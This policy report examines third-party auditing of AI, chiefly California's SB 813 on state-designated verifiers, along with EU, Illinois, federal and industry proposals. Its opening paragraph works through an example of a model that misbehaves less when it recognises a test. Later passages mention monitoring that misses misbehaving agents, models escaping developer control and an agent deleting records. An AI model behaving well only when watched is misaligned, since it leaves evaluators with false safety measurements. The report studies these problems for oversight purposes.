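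Running more tests doesn't correct for a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and misbehaves in only 0.1% of those, but misbehaves in 5% of real tasks and of tests it doesn't recognize. Testers will then measure a rate of about 0.6% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%), roughly an eighth of the true one. Running ten times as many tests would reduce the margin of error around 0.6% without moving the estimate closer to 5%. Records of ordinary use are a better guide, as they are for hospitals, but reviewers can see them only if the developer shares them, and customers may object to sharing their data.

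### Levels of assurance

Some researchers want auditors to state how much confidence their findings deserve, since no single audit can answer every question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits.

According to The Decoder, Level 1 of the proposal roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to the models. Each higher level should give more confidence in the findings, up to "treaty-grade" assurance at Level 4, which would presumably have to satisfy governments that don't trust each other. The proposal recommends Level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally. It defines audits as based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Auditors would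 examine a company's products, information security, internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. For example:

| Claim | Access needed to check it |
|---|---|
| The chatbot on sale refuses dangerous requests | An ordinary customer account |
| The underlying model lacks a dangerous ability | The model with its safeguards off |
| Monitoring catches agents that misbehave | Records of internal use, including cases the monitoring missed |
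| The company has no stronger model that it hasn't disclosed | Records of computing use that the company can't easily falsify |

METR's October review examined a claim of the third kind, about monitoring, using only the company's written account. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic should allow much stronger checks, but reviews of other developers don't automatically get the same access. A published level would show these differences to people who don't read the whole report. It could also mislead them if they mistook it for a safety rating, because a Level 4 audit could find with great confidence that a model is dangerous.

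AVERI doesn't plan to carry out audits as a business. Brundage told Fortune (2026) that accounting firms, testing firms or new companies could do the work. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which runs the AIUC-1 certificate and would benefit from more demand for AI audits. Current and former employees of frontier developers have also donated. These interests are a reason to examine who would profit from the proposed standards, though the case for auditing doesn't depend on who funds AVERI.

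### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has a public alternative to reviewers whom developers choose. In June 2026 it appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel under the AI Act, Stan reports. The act requires them to be independent of any AI provider. They advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and can formally alert it to a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU.

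An alert can lead the Commission to evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way bank regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges objects that bank examiners work for the government and that a bank can't send them away. The EU's system is closer to bank supervision on that point, because the right to examine a model comes from the law. METR's team does resemble bank examiners in its daily work, since its members work in Anthropic's offices and can ask its engineers questions.

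Independence from developers may also leave the panel with less expertise, because the people who best understand frontier models often work for the companies or move between them and outside groups. Since working on *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI transparency law, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The report says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. A government that wants independent reviewers may have to train many of them first.

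Public appointment doesn't guarantee thorough checks either. For years the FTC had the power to demand records from COPPA certifiers, yet it allowed weak programs to continue. The Commission might likewise hesitate to use its powers against a large developer. The panel is too new to judge by results. A good early test would be whether the Commission requests internal records like those METR now sees at Anthropic, and whether it requests them from developers that haven't invited outside reviewers.

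## California's 2026 law on AI verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, after the Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Under the law, California will approve private AI auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), and developers will decide whether to hire one. The European Union, by contrast, appoints public experts to examine frontier models.

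### What the state agency must do

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives California's Government Operations Agency another year to prepare. By January 1, 2028, according to the final text in GovBuddy, the agency must:

- write the application requirements for IVOs
- develop criteria for choosing them
- develop procedures for suspending or removing them
- publish the requirements and criteria, with a prominent statement that the state does not endorse any AI system

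The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO. Each IVO files its first annual report at least 12 months after its designation, so legislators probably won't see any reports before 2029 unless the agency finishes early.

The agency may also struggle to pay for oversight. An earlier version of the bill let the overseers charge IVOs fees to cover their costs, according to the bill's history on CalMatters' Digital Democracy, but the final law does not.

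### How an auditor qualifies

An applicant must describe its qualifications and the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it plans to use. Each IVO therefore proposes its own way of measuring safety. This makes sense in a field with few agreed tests, and it lets an IVO replace an outdated test without waiting for a new law.

SB 813 also lets an applicant propose tests that its future clients will easily pass. COPPA certifiers write their own guidelines too, but these must protect children at least as well as the FTC's rule. SB 813 sets no comparable minimum. Two IVOs could also test the same chatbot for different dangers, so buyers couldn't compare the results.

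In choosing IVOs, the agency must consider whether each one can assess the risks of AI systems in operation, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and stays independent of its clients. These criteria are a minimum, so the agency could probably add others, such as a set of tests that every IVO must run.

The agency can suspend an IVO for departures from appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, or conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence. These broad grounds could apply to an IVO that skipped promised reviews, as TRUSTe did.

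An IVO's annual report must summarize its standards and methods and describe any changes to its application, its governance or the funding that affects its independence. The report doesn't have to state how many clients the IVO audited, how many had serious problems or what later went wrong with their products. The agency therefore might not learn from these reports that an IVO has never criticized a client.

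IVOs may redact these reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must generally describe and justify each redaction, and they must keep the redacted information for five years.

### Audits of controls instead of products

The legislature changed the definition of an audit shortly before passing the law. In the previous draft, an auditor would assess whether an AI system met the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements needed to comply with state law. In the final law, a "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply.

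That makes the audits much more like SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which don't require product tests. The law doesn't stop an IVO from testing products as well, and the agency must look for auditors with expertise in the risks of AI systems. But a developer that wants a cheap audit can ask for a review of its controls alone.

Under the final law, California will designate auditors, but the law doesn't create a certificate for AI products. The 2025 versions of the bill did, and they required the certifier to withdraw it from any AI model that no longer met the requirements. A company could still advertise an audit by a "state-designated" organization, and customers might think the state had approved the product. The agency will post a disclaimer on its website, but few customers will see it there.

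### The shrinking legal reward

The bill's legal reward for developers became much weaker as it moved through the legislature.

| Version | Who would approve the private assessors | What an assessed developer would get in court |
|---|---|---|
| First 2025 version | Attorney General | An affirmative defense |
| Later 2025 version | Attorney General | A presumption that it had taken reasonable care |
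| January 2026 | A new state commission | No special protection |
| July 2026 amendments | A new state commission | An audit counts as evidence |
| Final law | Government Operations Agency | An audit counts as evidence |

The affirmative defense could have protected even a careless developer, while the presumption would have left the injured person to prove carelessness.

The final rule appeared in July 2026, among amendments listed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). It makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant to a lawsuit, whatever the auditor found, so the injured person could use the audit too. If an AI agent deleted a customer's records after the auditor had warned that it might, the warning would be strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

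The rule also leaves two gaps. It doesn't require an IVO to perform the audit, so a developer might get the same benefit from an auditor the state has never assessed. The audit must also follow a standard "identified under this chapter", but the final law dropped the state's duty to write such standards. The agency only has to identify and consider existing standards when it develops its criteria for IVOs, so courts may have to decide which of those standards count.

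A developer could probably have shown a jury a good audit even without SB 813, so the rule may matter mainly because it confirms that an audit does not decide the case.

### Fewer bad applicants, but fewer applicants

Dropping the stronger shield should reduce abuse, but it should reduce demand for audits too. Suppose a careless developer has a 10% chance each year of facing a $50 million lawsuit, and a careful one has a 1% chance. Without an audit, each would lose half of these suits. Suppose also that an affirmative defense defeats every suit, a presumption of care cuts the chance of losing to 30%, and an audit used as evidence cuts it to 45%. The average yearly savings would be:

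| Legal effect of the audit | Careless developer | Careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defense | $2.5 million | $250,000 |
| Presumption of care | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Evidence only | $250,000 | $25,000 |

If an audit costs $500,000, either of the stronger shields attracts only the careless developer, which is adverse selection. The final rule attracts neither developer. A strict auditor could deny the careless developer a certificate, but few developers would then have been certified under the bill.

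In 2025 the law firm Pillsbury told clients that certification could become "a strategic asset that delivers legal protection and reputational advantage". Most of that legal protection is now gone. SB 813 also expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. Demand for audits will have to come mainly from customers, insurers, or other laws that reward or require them, such as Texas's law, which gives a defense to companies that follow a recognized framework.

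Weak demand would be a drawback because auditors learn by auditing. But a small scheme with honest auditors is easier to expand than a large one that careless companies joined for protection. Legislators can add a reward later, once they have evidence about which audits find problems.

### Protection against capture

The rule that lets IVOs charge their clients market rates replaced a stricter one. An earlier 2026 draft defined an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The next draft dropped the word "financial" and added permission to charge market rates.

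The stricter wording might have been unworkable, because nobody had offered public money to pay the auditors. But without it, the law does not directly limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one client. This matters most for frontier AI, which has few developers. An IVO with four clients paying equal fees would lose a quarter of its income if one left over a report.

Market rates can also be too low. Before the reform in Gujarat, many plants paid less for an audit than a proper one cost. California's agency could treat a fee as reasonable only if it covers the cost of the work.

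SB 813 has no provision for assigning auditors to companies, for back-checks (in which a second auditor repeats some of the first one's work) or for publishing audit results. An IVO doesn't have to send its findings to the agency either. These are serious omissions, given that auditors in Gujarat became far more honest under a package that included random assignment and back-checks. Random assignment would be hard to enforce in a voluntary scheme, but back-checks would be easier. The agency could try to make agreeing to them a condition of every IVO's designation.

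The law also requires the working groups that advise the agency on standards and criteria to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know how AI systems fail, and an engineer from one company has reason to point out a test that favors another. But all of their employers benefit from tests that are cheap and easy to pass.

Consumer and labor groups have no guaranteed place, because the agency must consult them only "as appropriate". The July version would have given civil society, workers and the Attorney General one seat each on a seven-member state commission, and AI businesses two. The working groups can only advise, and the agency must report their findings to the legislature, which limits the harm if companies dominate them. Still, the change from the July version made it easier for the industry to influence the rules.

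### A registry of AI auditors

CIO Dive reports that a companion measure, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The registry covers AI auditors generally, while an IVO must also show expertise in assessing AI risks. An earlier version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 became law, but the final version does not include that condition.

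The registry addresses an objection that had helped block compulsory audits. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups argued, in a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession. They wanted auditors to have recognized credentials and to face consequences for misconduct. According to the committee, California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits by July 2026, despite several attempts. One attempt was an early version of the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, which would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General.

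The trade groups had an interest in avoiding audits, but their point about credentials was fair. A company gains little from a compulsory audit if nobody can tell a good auditor from a bad one. Registration alone won't solve this, because an auditor could advertise that it was on the list before anyone had examined its work, as new accounting firms can before their first peer review.

### Other states

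Illinois chose compulsory audits when its legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, *Trust but Verify* named Illinois and New York as states with frameworks inspired by California's frontier AI law. SB 315 covers large-model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance.

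The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, the methods used, the information reviewed and the auditor's conflicts of interest. State officials can read the full report, and the developer must publish a summary. These rules are much better than SB 813 at getting findings to people who can act on them. But the developer writes the plan and hires the auditor, so an auditor could honestly report full compliance with a weak plan.

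The RAISE Act is New York's law on frontier AI. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, argues that the state should require assessments and bar developers from using confidentiality agreements to withhold the findings from regulators. SB 813 has no rule against such agreements either.

Ohio has considered its own IVO bill, and Connecticut has considered a pilot program. The trade group TechNet told California legislators that developers could face several conflicting sets of best practices. That could raise costs without improving safety. However, SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable and to accept audits done for similar requirements, so a developer might be able to use one audit in both Illinois and California.

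### Federal and industry proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal center would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. Developers would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff. The center would receive the results, refer possible violations to the Attorney General and discipline IVOs that broke the rules.

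Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents major technology firms, praised Obernolte's bill. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the bill would leave oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to protect people from AI.

Anthropic published a proposal for compulsory evaluations the same month. Under it, an evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish a review. Anthropic also suggested public or pooled funding so that evaluators wouldn't depend on any one developer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block the release of models that don't meet high safety standards, as aviation regulators do with aircraft. Anthropic already opens its records to METR, so such a law might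 be less of a burden for it than for rivals that don't.

| Plan | Does a developer have to use an auditor? | Who must receive the findings? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | No | Nobody outside the company |
| SB 315, Illinois | Yes, yearly for large frontier developers | State officials can get the report, and the public gets a summary |
| Great American AI Act, federal draft | Yes, twice a year for large frontier developers | A federal center, which would publish combined findings |
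| Anthropic's proposal | Yes, for developers of advanced AI | The public |

None of the three compulsory plans appears to protect audited developers from lawsuits. That incentive is unnecessary because the law itself would create the demand for audits. This is a major advantage over a voluntary program, which has to attract companies with a reward and may attract the wrong ones.

Frontier developers have also called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. More than 100 researchers and other signatories responded with conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access, and have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Like SB 813, the letter rejects payment that depends on the findings. But SB 813 doesn't expressly stop an IVO from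 selling a client other services, such as advice on how to pass the audit. The agency would have to forbid that through its conflict-of-interest rules.

Other proposals would change who pays or chooses the auditor. Tech Policy Press warns that many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the AI companies they assess. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now choose any outside assessors themselves. Of these proposals, the clearinghouse is the most similar to the pool of money that paid Gujarat's auditors.

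In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in a White House AI accord and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favored accredited firms, but California's agency will also have to answer that question.

### The case for California's approach

Fathom, an organization that promotes independent AI assurance, sponsored the bill. Its *Congressional Briefing* argues that AI needs continuous oversight because developers keep updating their models and the same model can behave differently in different settings. It also argues that the assurance field has too little investment and needs institutions and incentives to grow.

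State senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the law as a flexible, voluntary framework in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. He says California had to lead because the federal government was unable or unwilling to assess AI's risks.

The argument for flexibility is sound, because a legislature that wrote a specific test into law in 2026 might be stuck with it long after developers had learned to pass it. But the final law doesn't ensure the continuous oversight that Fathom wants, because it sets no schedule for audits and doesn't require a new audit when a developer changes its model.

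Some of the bill's supporters had defended a stronger version. In July the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, praised a plan in which California would set goals for safety, privacy, security and accuracy, and independent experts would verify whether AI systems met them. That version had a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for systems that did substantially better. The final law has neither standard, so its supporters' case now depends mostly on building a profession of auditors.

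### Objections

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the seven commissioners in the July version couldn't have enough expertise to set standards for health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. Legislators then replaced the commission with an existing agency and working groups. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7, and it approved the final one by 37 to 0. The weaker text may have won over some opponents, although that summer's incidents with AI agents could also have changed votes.

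Consumer advocates have different worries. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

SB 813 does little to prevent the first problem. The 2025 versions required certifiers to have a plan for specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, and AI models that escape their developers' control. The final law doesn't list any, so an IVO could specialize in the dangers that are easiest to audit.

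The law is broad enough to cover products whose harms are neglected, such as hiring software and children's toys, as well as frontier models. But it doesn't direct auditors to focus on the people these products affect, who may have no way to request an audit or see its results.

The law addresses the third warning most effectively. Legislators dropped the affirmative defense and the presumption of care, which made it much harder for a company to use a careless audit to escape responsibility, though it could still use one to reassure customers.

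New York City's law on hiring software suggests that even compulsory audits can achieve little. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a bias audit and publish the results. The Center for Democracy and Technology says the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. *Null Compliance* (2024) found that the law did little for ordinary job seekers because the information was hard to find and use. The paper also warned lawmakers about giving too much discretion to the companies they regulate.

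SB 813 leaves companies more discretion than New York City's law, since a developer can decline an audit or commission one and keep the results private. But poorly designed compulsory audits would not necessarily be better. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology notes that researchers still find it very hard to build AI tests that reliably measure what they are meant to measure. California could use the voluntary period to find out which tests work, but only if the agency persuades IVOs to share their results, because the law doesn't require them to.
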